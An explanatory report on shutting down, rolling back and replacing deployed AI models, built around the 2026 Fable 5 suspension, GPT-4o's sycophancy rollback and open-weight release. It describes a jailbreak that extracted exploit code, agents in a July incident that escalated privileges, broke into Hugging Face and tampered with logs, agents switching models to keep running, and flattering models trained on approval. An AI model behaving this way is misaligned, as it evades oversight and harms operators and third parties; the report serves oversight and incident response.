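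Google Cloud put the model on its Agent Platform on the day of release, as Gerstenhaber announced in *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Microsoft sells Claude models through Foundry, which customers reach with their existing accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure supplies the authentication, billing, networking and data controls, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). Those controls determine who may send a request, but they do not show whose machines answer it, which anyone trying to shut down the instances needs to know.

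A model's weights have to be on the machines that run it. If AWS operates the machines behind Bedrock, those machines hold a usable copy of Fable 5 in their chips' memory. A company can encrypt the stored file so that only someone with the decryption key can use it to start a new instance. If Anthropic alone held that key, it could prevent restarts without the host's help, but instances already running would continue because they no longer need the key. Only someone who controls the machines can stop those instances, so a developer that holds the only key still needs the host to shut the model down completely.

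AWS's status notice from the night of the withdrawal is good evidence that AWS, not Anthropic, controlled access to the model on Bedrock. In the copy at Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Reuters carried the same statement in *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic would hardly have asked if it could have cut off access itself. AWS's notice and Anthropic's statements refer only to access, not to deleting weights or withdrawing decryption keys. The same model came back in July, so someone must have kept the weights, and the withdrawal was a suspension.

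### Four switches

A program that calls Fable 5 on Bedrock sends the model's name, the customer's credentials, and an address that determines which region receives the request. The host can block any of the three or close the service.

Blocking a customer means refusing that customer's credentials. Anthropic can do this alone on its own platform. On Bedrock or Foundry, the customer's account is with the cloud company, so Anthropic would normally have to find out who the customer is and ask the cloud company to act.

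Blocking a version means refusing every request for one model, which is what the companies did in June. AWS told its customers that all other models, including Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, still worked. Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on June 29, while Fable 5 was still suspended. A block has to cover every name and address for a model, or customers can still reach it through the ones left out. AWS documents one name for Fable 5 in a single region, another for the United States and a third for worldwide use, as well as two kinds of address.

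Blocking a region closes the service at data centres in one part of the world. It does not reliably cut off the people who live there, because they can connect to data centres elsewhere. In *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod used the model through an address in Virginia. The model's US-wide name also lets AWS send a request to any of three American regions, so closing one of them may not cut off any customers.

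Closing a whole service such as Bedrock would also stop every other developer's models on it and harm customers who have never used Claude.

Cloud companies ordinarily withdraw models very differently. AWS promises in its product documentation page *Claude Fable 5* that the model will not reach its end of life before June 9, 2027, and that a legacy period of at least six months will come first. This procedure is meant to spare customers a sudden loss, but an emergency stop has to override it. In June, customers learned of the stop as it happened.

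The survey *Beyond Training* lists off-switches of this kind among twenty ways of governing deployed models. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in production, but the survey considers them ready only if the deployer, the company that serves the model to users, cooperates. On Bedrock the deployer is AWS. A deployer that wanted to keep a popular model could announce its withdrawal and continue serving it under another name. The survey includes lying about which model is running among the threats from deployers, and it rates no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

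### June 9 to July 1, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came with strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

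The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including access by Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses. Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

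Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model, according to a source familiar with the company who spoke to Fortune and is cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). If the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, they ended at 6:51 pm. Anthropic's status page announced the suspension on its website and API at 8:50 pm, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted its notice 36 minutes later, four hours and five minutes after the order. The companies may have ended access before they told customers, so these times don't show whether Anthropic met the deadline.

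The evidence for the other hosts is less direct. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), an article on the trade site The State of AI, reports that Foundry and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot lost the model at the same time as AWS's two services, and that sessions already under way began to fail. Google Cloud's withdrawal has to be inferred from Anthropic's announcement that it was removing access for all users and its later promise to re-enable the model on Google Cloud.

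The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1, with a new classifier, and promised to restore it on other companies' clouds as quickly as possible. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

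| Route to Fable 5 | Evidence of the stop | Evidence of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website and API | Status notice, 8:50 pm ET, June 12 | Anthropic restored it on July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS notice, 9:26 pm ET, June 12 | Worked in part by 2:50 am ET, July 1 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Loss reported by The State of AI, no hour given | Return promised on June 30 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Loss reported by The State of AI, no hour given | Return promised on June 30 |
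| Google Cloud | Anthropic's removal of access for all users | Return promised on June 30 |

The time for Bedrock comes from Classmethod, whose engineer got an answer from the model at 3:50 p.m. in Japan. Access returned unevenly, with the US-wide name working but the worldwide name producing errors. AWS now listed the model as active in five regions, up from two at launch, but Stockholm, one of the original two, was missing. Requests to a newer kind of address failed in all five regions with a message that the model did not exist. Classmethod had not tried that address before the suspension, so this failure may have been unrelated to the suspension.

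The stop appears to have ended all access to Fable 5. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026), a small monitoring site, sent test requests every five minutes to Anthropic's API and to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, and showed the model as offline since June 12. This evidence comes from outside the companies, but it covers only two of many routes. No report of a route left open has appeared in the accounts of Anthropic, AWS or the press, and with so many customers wanting the model back, a gap would probably have attracted attention. The loss of access does not show that every instance ended, since a user who gets a refusal cannot tell whether an instance is idle or has ended.

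The withdrawal was also easy in several respects. Anthropic disagreed but complied within hours, and AWS did what Anthropic asked. None of the companies has reported that the model did anything to keep itself running. Customers had been using it for only three days and could still use Anthropic's other models, which limited the damage. Withdrawal would have been harder with a developer unwilling to comply, or with a product that hospitals had relied on for a year.

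### The reason for the order and the objection to it

The government cited national security but did not specify the danger in its letter. Most of what is known about its reasoning comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With certain prompts, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report and acted on it. Amazon also hosted the model and had to withdraw it.

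Anthropic objected on the night of the order. It said the technique was narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. The company argued that if one narrow example justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

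Later tests supported the company's factual claims. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the demonstration of an exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public knows all of this through Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, though it would have been rash to misreport the view of a government body it was still negotiating with.

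The government's position is stronger than the Amazon report alone suggests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. An official who hears on a Friday that someone has bypassed those safeguards does not know how much further the next person will get. The tests that answered that question for this technique took place over the following two weeks. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was released without Fable 5's classifiers. A way around those classifiers would not make Mythos 5 more dangerous, so the worry was probably about the underlying model.

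That might justify a pause of a few days for testing, but it is harder to see how it justifies almost three weeks, or an order aimed at nationality, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. Three of the companies drafting the scale are also hosts that would have to carry out a stop, so a shared score could prevent an argument when time is short.

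### Why the stop covered everyone

The order called for a narrow stop, but Anthropic could only carry out a broad one. An API key identifies an account, usually a business's, and that business may employ people of many nationalities. When someone uses Fable 5 inside another company's product, the request reaches Anthropic from that company rather than from the user. Anthropic would have had to rely on each customer to check its own users' citizenship, and it could not arrange that on a Friday evening.

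Several researchers have proposed that cloud companies verify their customers' identity, much as banks do. *Beyond Training* describes why this is harder for a finished model than for training. Training involves a few large customers who book machines for long periods, while requests to a finished model are small, numerous and often sent by other programs. Verifying identity also means collecting personal information, which raises privacy problems. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Firms that adopt such controls will be able to cut off only some users, but they will have to ask everyone for proof of nationality.

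A developer that admits customers from a list can withdraw or restore a model for each customer separately. Anthropic had chosen the few organisations that used Mythos 5 one by one, so it could readmit some of the American ones after June 26 and keep the others waiting. It had no such list for Fable 5, which was open to anyone with an account.

### An agent can change models

On the night of the withdrawal, Notion, which makes note-taking and office software, disabled Fable 5 in its product. In a notice preserved in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), it told customers that any custom agents set to use Fable 5 would use Opus 4.8 instead. This was convenient for customers because their agents kept their tasks, but it also shows that withdrawing a model does not necessarily stop what an agent is doing.

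This is the understudy problem that Thinh Nguyen described to USA Today. A harness may keep a list of models to try, and each one gets the same instructions and notes as the one before it. If all the models come from one developer, that developer can still end the activity by blocking the account. If they come from five developers, all five have to act, and four may not know anything is wrong.

An attack that requires a model as capable as Mythos 5 will fail if the attacker has only weaker models to replace it. Anthropic's objection to the June order rests on the opposite case, in which the replacement is capable enough. If Opus 4.8, which stayed available, could do everything in the Amazon report, then withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop an attacker from doing those things, and the withdrawal made sense only as a precaution against abilities that other models lacked.

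Stopping a model therefore requires different control points from stopping an activity. If the model itself is dangerous, the developer and the hosts have to block it for everyone, including people it might help. If one company's agent is sending fraudulent invoices, withdrawing its model worldwide would be excessive and ineffective. The people who run the harness can cut off the agent's access to email and payments without asking Anthropic or AWS. If the fraudster runs the harness, this won't work, so the developers and the companies whose services the agent uses each have to block the fraudster separately.

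The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for organisations that run their own agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents like the one OpenAI had in July. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes it in full. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at once, and warns that this may take more than stopping the agent's own process. They should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and disconnect it from the infrastructure that runs its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agent, its supporting systems and the service that runs the model should be separate where possible, which would give staff a connection to cut.

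Several of the NCSC's other recommendations are general security advice but also apply to the replaceable model. The NCSC advises organisations to deny an agent network access by default and permit only the connections it needs. An agent that can reach only one developer's API cannot switch to another developer's model. The NCSC also suggests that a proxy, an intermediate server through which the agent's traffic passes, can add passwords and keys to requests without showing them to the agent, so the agent cannot take them elsewhere. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that staff can revoke one agent's access without disturbing the rest.

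The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access for an agent to no outside access, with the model running on the organisation's own hardware. The strictest level blocks replacements from outside, but a withdrawal like the one in June would not stop the model, because the developer has no remote service to switch off. The organisation itself then has to be able to stop the model.

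The NCSC intends to replace this interim advice with formal guidance. The advice is for organisations that want to keep control of their agents, and it will not stop an operator who wants the agent to survive. Gulf News, in an opinion article that draws on the advice, also warns that connected services can still be processing the agent's earlier instructions when the dashboard shows no activity.

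### Arrangements to make beforehand

A developer with models on several clouds needs an inventory detailed enough to act on. "Available on AWS" is too vague when AWS has two separate services, several regions, and more than one name for the same model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend recording who hosts a model and who only sends it requests, which helps here because the two groups need different messages. Hosts have to receive a stop order and carry it out, while companies that only send requests lose the model whether they act or not. For example, Notion's agents would have lost Fable 5 even if Notion had done nothing, though its customers would have seen errors instead of a notice.

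The contracts with the hosts should allow an immediate stop regardless of any promised notice period, and name the people at the developer who may request one. Hosts need to verify these requests, because otherwise pranksters or competitors could easily take a product off the market with an urgent email about a dangerous model, but spending the night looking for someone to confirm the email would defeat the purpose of an immediate stop. The companies can deal with both risks by exchanging named contacts and agreeing in advance on how to verify a request. Those contacts have to be reachable at all hours. The June order, for example, came at the end of a Friday afternoon. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and its hosts also need someone available at all hours to take its calls.

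Rehearsal should include the agents as well as the people. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. It should run the drill while the agents are working together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group. A drill for a multi-cloud service would also have to include the cloud companies. A developer could withdraw a little-used version from every cloud and see how long each takes, which would be far less disruptive than finding out with its best model.

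The companies should also agree in advance on who can approve a restart, as Gulf News recommends. When several companies host the model, the developer must make sure that none of them restores it early, which could happen if an automatic process tries to repair a service that is down.

Finally, each host should confirm that it has stopped the model, and the developer should check. It is easy to check whether the model still responds to requests. On July 1, Classmethod's engineer tried each region and model name on Bedrock to see where Fable 5 had come back, and the same requests on the night of June 12 would have shown whether it was gone. Only the host can count the instances still loaded on its machines, so its confirmation should state how many it found and how many it shut down.

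## Returning to an earlier version and repairing the effects

Once every host has confirmed that a model is off, the developer has to decide what to run instead and what to do about the damage. "Rollback" can mean loading earlier weights or restoring the software and data around the model, such as its instructions, its permissions or the database it works on. Some people also use the word loosely for undoing what the model did in the world, although loading an old model does not reverse a payment or recover a leaked file.

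A developer can restore an earlier setting without restoring earlier model weights. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally changed a setting, and GPT-5.2 began spending less time on questions for which users had asked for extended thinking. The company restored the setting on February 4, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Returning to older weights would not have helped, because the fault was in the setting.

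### When earlier weights solve the problem

Loading earlier weights works only if the developer kept them, they lack the fault, there are enough chips to run them, and the software that depends on the model still works with them. Rolling back is easiest when the latest update introduced the fault, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was feeding their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT gives the model, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours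 because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

The fault came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially judged that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The company had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a model trained on approval will naturally do well in a trial that measures approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

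OpenAI could meet all four conditions. It still had the previous version, which had been serving the same users on the same chips a few days earlier and gave more balanced answers. In June 2025 it also rolled back o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after releasing a new version. That time, automatic monitoring had alerted the company to a rise in flagged content.

The restored GPT-4o probably still had a milder form of the fault. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or flattering users, in GPT-4o for a while before the update. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes a post from that summer in which OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Fortune (2025) reported that experts see sycophancy as an industry-wide problem and think fully removing it would take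 substantial changes in how developers train models.

### A fault with no clean version behind it

A fault from early training is much harder to deal with. OpenAI makes each update by further training a base model, which has already been through a long first stage of training on a large body of data. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. If the base model has a fault that later training does not remove, all five updates have it, and so do the versions that customers have trained further for their own purposes. Going back to any earlier version of GPT-4o would not remove the fault.

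A developer that saves versions during training can search them for the last one made before a fault appeared. If the fault persists in all later versions, the developer can test the middle version, rule out the half in which the fault cannot have started, and repeat. With 64 saved versions, this takes six tests. The method requires a reliable test for the fault, which OpenAI did not have for sycophancy until after its rollback. Retraining from the last version without the fault may also take months.

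Sometimes the developer cannot trust any recent version. The research model behind the July 2026 incident was trained while agents were already exchanging forbidden messages and reaching the internet, so it could have learned the behaviour in training. OpenAI stopped the whole family of models and everything derived from it, and did not replace them with an earlier version.

### The return of GPT-4o

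Even a clean version becomes harder to restore as it ages, because developers retire old models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give only two weeks' notice for a preview. It can retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons.

A shortage of chips can also limit a rollback. If the old model answers 60 requests in the time the new one answers 100, moving all the traffic back takes about two-thirds more chips, and a developer without them must ration the service. When OpenAI brought back several older models in August 2025, it offered GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its Pro plan. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "it costs a lot of GPUs".

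Customers' software changes too. A retailer may have rewritten its agent's instructions to suit the new model, or begun sending it documents that are too long for the old one. OpenAI advises customers who are moving to a newer model to run typical requests through both and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. A customer who might need to return to the old model quickly should run that comparison in advance, and repeat it whenever the software changes.

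People can depend on a particular version as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a notice period and moved existing conversations to the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and emotional nuance, and who found that GPT-5's differences disrupted that work. On August 8, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by August 12 it was again available by default to all paying users. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

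OpenAI did not need to prepare GPT-4o for this return because it had never stopped serving the model to other companies through its API. The protest is a more troubling precedent because the warmth that subscribers wanted back is close to the flattery that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. A developer that removes this kind of fault may therefore face demands to restore it. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, argued that a chatbot should be careful about giving life advice, but that people who already rely on it for such advice can be hurt if it changes without warning.

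Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported, but OpenAI gave 15 days. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The share must have been higher among paying customers, the only people who could choose it. Business customers kept it until April 3 in the custom assistants they had built, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Two versions remain available through the API until January 14, 2027. OpenAI announced that date three months ahead, which looks short compared with the six months' notice it promises for generally available models.

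### The same model with a new safeguard

Anthropic had no older version of Fable 5 to restore in June 2026, because it had released the model only three days before withdrawing it. On July 1 it brought back the same model with a new classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

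Adding a classifier to Fable 5 instead of returning to Opus 4.8 is what software engineers call fixing forward. It is quicker than retraining, and customers keep nearly everything the new model can do. But the hacking ability that probably worried the government is still in the weights, and the classifier covers only one known way of reaching it. Using Opus 4.8 for everything would have removed access to Fable 5's extra abilities, but it would not have stopped the behaviour in Amazon's report, which Opus 4.8 could reproduce. According to Anthropic's evidence, that behaviour was routine defensive work, so the classifier was a reasonable remedy. It would be a weak remedy for a jailbreak that opened up everything the model could do, until someone had found out why the safeguards had failed.

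### Why restored infrastructure can fail again

Restoring the software around a model carries a similar risk. A backup from the day before an attack contains the flaw that let the attacker in, and it may also contain something the attacker planted earlier. Any passwords the attacker copied will still work after the restoration. OpenAI's repair of its package service in July 2026 lasted only about a day after testing resumed, because the company had blocked only the flaws it knew about. On July 19, a different model's agents recovered key material left in the service's storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI then began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage.

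Responders need to know when the tampering began so that they can restore a copy from before that date. If they cannot establish the date, building from scratch is safer. They also need to repair the flaw and replace the keys before they reconnect anything.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Suppose a software company uses an agent to pay suppliers, maintain customer records and publish code updates. Between midnight and four in the morning, before someone stops it, the agent pays 40 invoices into the wrong accounts, changes 300 customer records and publishes a faulty update that exposes a password.

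| Action | When staff can cancel or reverse it | What they can do otherwise | What the logs must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The bank has not yet completed it | Ask the recipient for the money, or bear the loss | The bank's reference number and the payment's current status |
| Changed record | The old value survives and nobody has acted on the new one | Correct the record and compensate anyone who suffered from the error | The old and new values, the time, and who has used the record since |
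| Published code | Nobody has installed it | Warn users and publish a corrected version | Who downloaded which version, and when |
| Exposed password | Nobody has used it before staff replace it | Replace it and trace what the intruder did | Every use of the password since its exposure |

The company has to ask the bank whether each of the 40 payments is pending, completed or still possible to stop, as Gulf News advises. The agent's log records only that it gave the instruction.

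If the log has the old values, staff can repair the records by reversing the agent's changes one by one. This is slower than restoring last night's copy of the database, but restoring the copy would also erase every correct change that staff and customers have made since. If the same database lists payments, restoring it would remove the entries for 40 payments that really left the bank, and an agent restarted on the old data might pay the invoices a second time.

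How hard it is to undo a code change depends on how far the change has spread. During the July incident, an agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the proposal was closed before the change reached any product. Agents had also copied private data to public pages, and deleting such a page does not remove the copies other people have made. Stolen passwords are easier to deal with because the owner can make them useless by replacing them.

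An accurate log can still mislead investigators about who was responsible. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent took every action in it. To separate the attacker's payments from the ordinary ones, investigators need to know what requests the agent received and where each came from. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC similarly wants organisations to be able to attribute each action to a particular system or user.

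Operators also need to keep the logs intact. In another of the Australian centre's scenarios, someone outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. Operators can prevent this by sending the logs to a separate machine where the agent cannot change or delete them. METR and Redwood found that the July agents had in fact tried to tamper with logs.

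Making actions reversible beforehand takes less work than repairing their effects later. The software company could hold every payment for a few hours, keep the old value of each record, and release code to a few customers first. Since September 2025, OpenAI has instructed its models in its published rules to prefer reversible approaches and to disclose irreversible actions. A faulty model may ignore such a rule, but a delay at the bank applies whatever the model does. The Australian centre and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the agent in this example.

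### Repair across several owners

The software company owns most of the logs it needs. Repair is harder when the agent's actions have crossed into other organisations, each of which can see only its own part. In July, OpenAI had the agents' files, while Hugging Face had the traces of the break-in. Matching credentials connected the two investigations, as did Hugging Face's records, which contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

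Hugging Face had to do much of the repair itself, although it had neither built nor run the agents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the company reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 logged events, closed the two routes by which agents had run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Because the guardrails on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, Hugging Face did the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

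The work grows quickly with the number of owners. If each owner has to compare its records with every other owner's, n owners need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is one for two owners and 45 for ten. A single investigator could instead collect one set of records from each of the ten, but some owners will refuse to share theirs and others will have kept none. The Australian centre also warns that agents may accept each other's false outputs as true. Errors can therefore spread between owners, and an owner whose own agent worked perfectly may still have records to correct.

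Restoring a model has the same difficulty. On a multi-cloud service, the developer can ask a few known hosts to load the old version. When many people run their own copies, each has to decide whether to go back, and some will ignore the request.

### Safe fallback

Under a proposal known as *safe fallback*, regulators would require AI providers to have a plan for each important use of a model, tested before any emergency, for taking the model offline without badly disrupting the work it does. In most cases a weaker but more trustworthy model would take over, and in others ordinary software or people would.

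Suppose a bank uses a model to watch its network for intruders, and the developer receives credible reports that instances of this model are cooperating in an attack. The developer notifies the bank and redirects the bank's requests to an older model, with instructions already adapted for it. Meanwhile, the bank's security staff watch the network more closely, because the older model will miss more intrusions. The developer restores the newer model after finding and correcting the fault. Both companies have practised these steps beforehand.

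The closest precedent is the rule that hospitals must have a backup power supply, so that a generator can keep patients safe when the grid fails. But an AI provider would switch off its own model on purpose, whereas a power cut is usually outside a hospital's control. A generator also supplies the same electricity as the grid, while it is often unclear what can replace an AI model.

A fallback makes a company more willing to act on an alarm. In the earlier example, the company expected to lose $20 million itself by leaving a faulty system running and $50 million by stopping it, so it kept the system on. If a fallback serves enough customers to cut the cost of stopping to $10 million, the company will stop the system. But unless the law requires a fallback, the company has little reason to pay for one, because most of the harm a fallback prevents would fall on other people.

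AI companies can already switch users to another model in limited cases. OpenAI moves ChatGPT subscribers to a smaller model when they reach their usage limit, and Anthropic does something similar with requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. Customers are less well prepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure, but the result was well above its own forecast of 60 per cent. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models and so face a greater risk from a shutdown. He advises firms to list the processes that rely on AI and prepare a fallback for the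 most important ones.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was an unplanned test of rollback. Notion had a replacement ready, so its customers' agents kept working with Opus 4.8. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences had no equal replacement. Within two days, more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, had signed a letter asking the government to lift its ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that such a blunt restriction could slow the repair of software flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

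Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the government withdraws a model because it is too good at hacking, a safe replacement has to be worse at hacking. A fallback can keep customer service running, but the people who used the model's hacking skill for defence will suffer.

### When the fallback has the same fault

A more serious objection is that the replacement may be faulty too. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight in 1996, the backup guidance unit ran the same software as the main one, and the same error made both fail within a tenth of a second of each other. An older model from the same developer may likewise share a base model, training data or reward signals with the model it replaces. Switching to another developer's model may not help if the fault is common across developers, as sycophancy is.

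How much this matters depends on two quantities. Let H be the harm that the main model would do if it kept running, q the probability that the fallback has the same fault, and h the harm that the fallback would do if it has. Switching replaces an expected harm of H with one of

q × h.

Rolling back does little good if the earlier version probably shares the fault and could do almost as much damage, as may be true of last month's version of the same model. But a fallback that probably shares the fault can still be useful if it could do much less damage. Suppose the current model's fault could cause $10 billion of damage, and the fallback has an even chance of sharing the fault but could cause only $100 million. Switching to the fallback reduces the expected damage to $50 million. The operator can make a shared fault less likely by choosing a model with a different training history, and can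 limit the damage by choosing a weaker model or removing permissions, for example by letting the fallback draft payments but not send them.

How much protection comes from replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 depends on whether Opus 4.8 has the same abilities. Opus 4.8 could also do what Amazon's report described, so sending it those blocked requests gives little protection unless its own safeguards refuse them. The replacement does protect against misuse of the stronger hacking abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 does not have them.

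An operator that knows what the fault is can test the fallback for it before switching. At first it may not know, which is why the company in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case refused to restore earlier models until it had checked them. Ordinary software and trained people are the replacements least likely to share a language model's faults. A hospital that uses a model to check medication doses can return the task to pharmacists, if it still employs enough of them and they have kept in practice.

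## Stopping a model whose weights are public

OpenAI could return GPT-4o to its previous version in April 2025 because it ran the service. It gave up that option for another model, gpt-oss-120b, when it published the model's weights that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two releases and reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If someone finds a serious fault in the model, OpenAI can take down its own page and advise people to stop using it, but it has no reliable way to keep them from using or sharing the copies they already have.

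### Why nobody can take back a release

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence. The report concludes that once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can roll back all the existing copies.

Weights are an ordinary file, so a copy can do everything the original can, and making one costs little more than the storage. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Deleting a copy achieves much less than recalling a car, because anyone who still has the weights can replace the deleted copy in an afternoon.

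The developer also doesn't know who has the copies. Hugging Face counts downloads, but these are a poor guide to the number of holders. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its records from June 2020 to August 2025, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. One company may account for thousands of downloads if its servers fetch the file each time they start, and someone who downloads it once may pass it on to thousands of people. The developer therefore doesn't know N in the completeness ratio n/N, and learns of n only from holders who choose to report that they have stopped.

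A downloaded copy also runs without contacting its developer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all these powers over a copy someone else downloaded, which may be running offline. The developer could supply software that asks for permission before running the model, as Control Room does inside OpenAI. But anyone with the copy can delete that check or run the weights with other software, and Casper and colleagues describe disabling such external safeguards as trivial.

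A correction works only where the holder of a copy installs it. Someone exploiting the fault has no reason to install it. A holder who means well may have trained the model further for their own purposes, and would have to repeat that work on the corrected version. Toh and Jain describe how one release leads to many models as people retrain it, merge it with others, compress it, build agents on it and upload the results for others to change again. Some of these models have the original fault, and others have faults that the developer never saw. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

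### Three attempts at withdrawal

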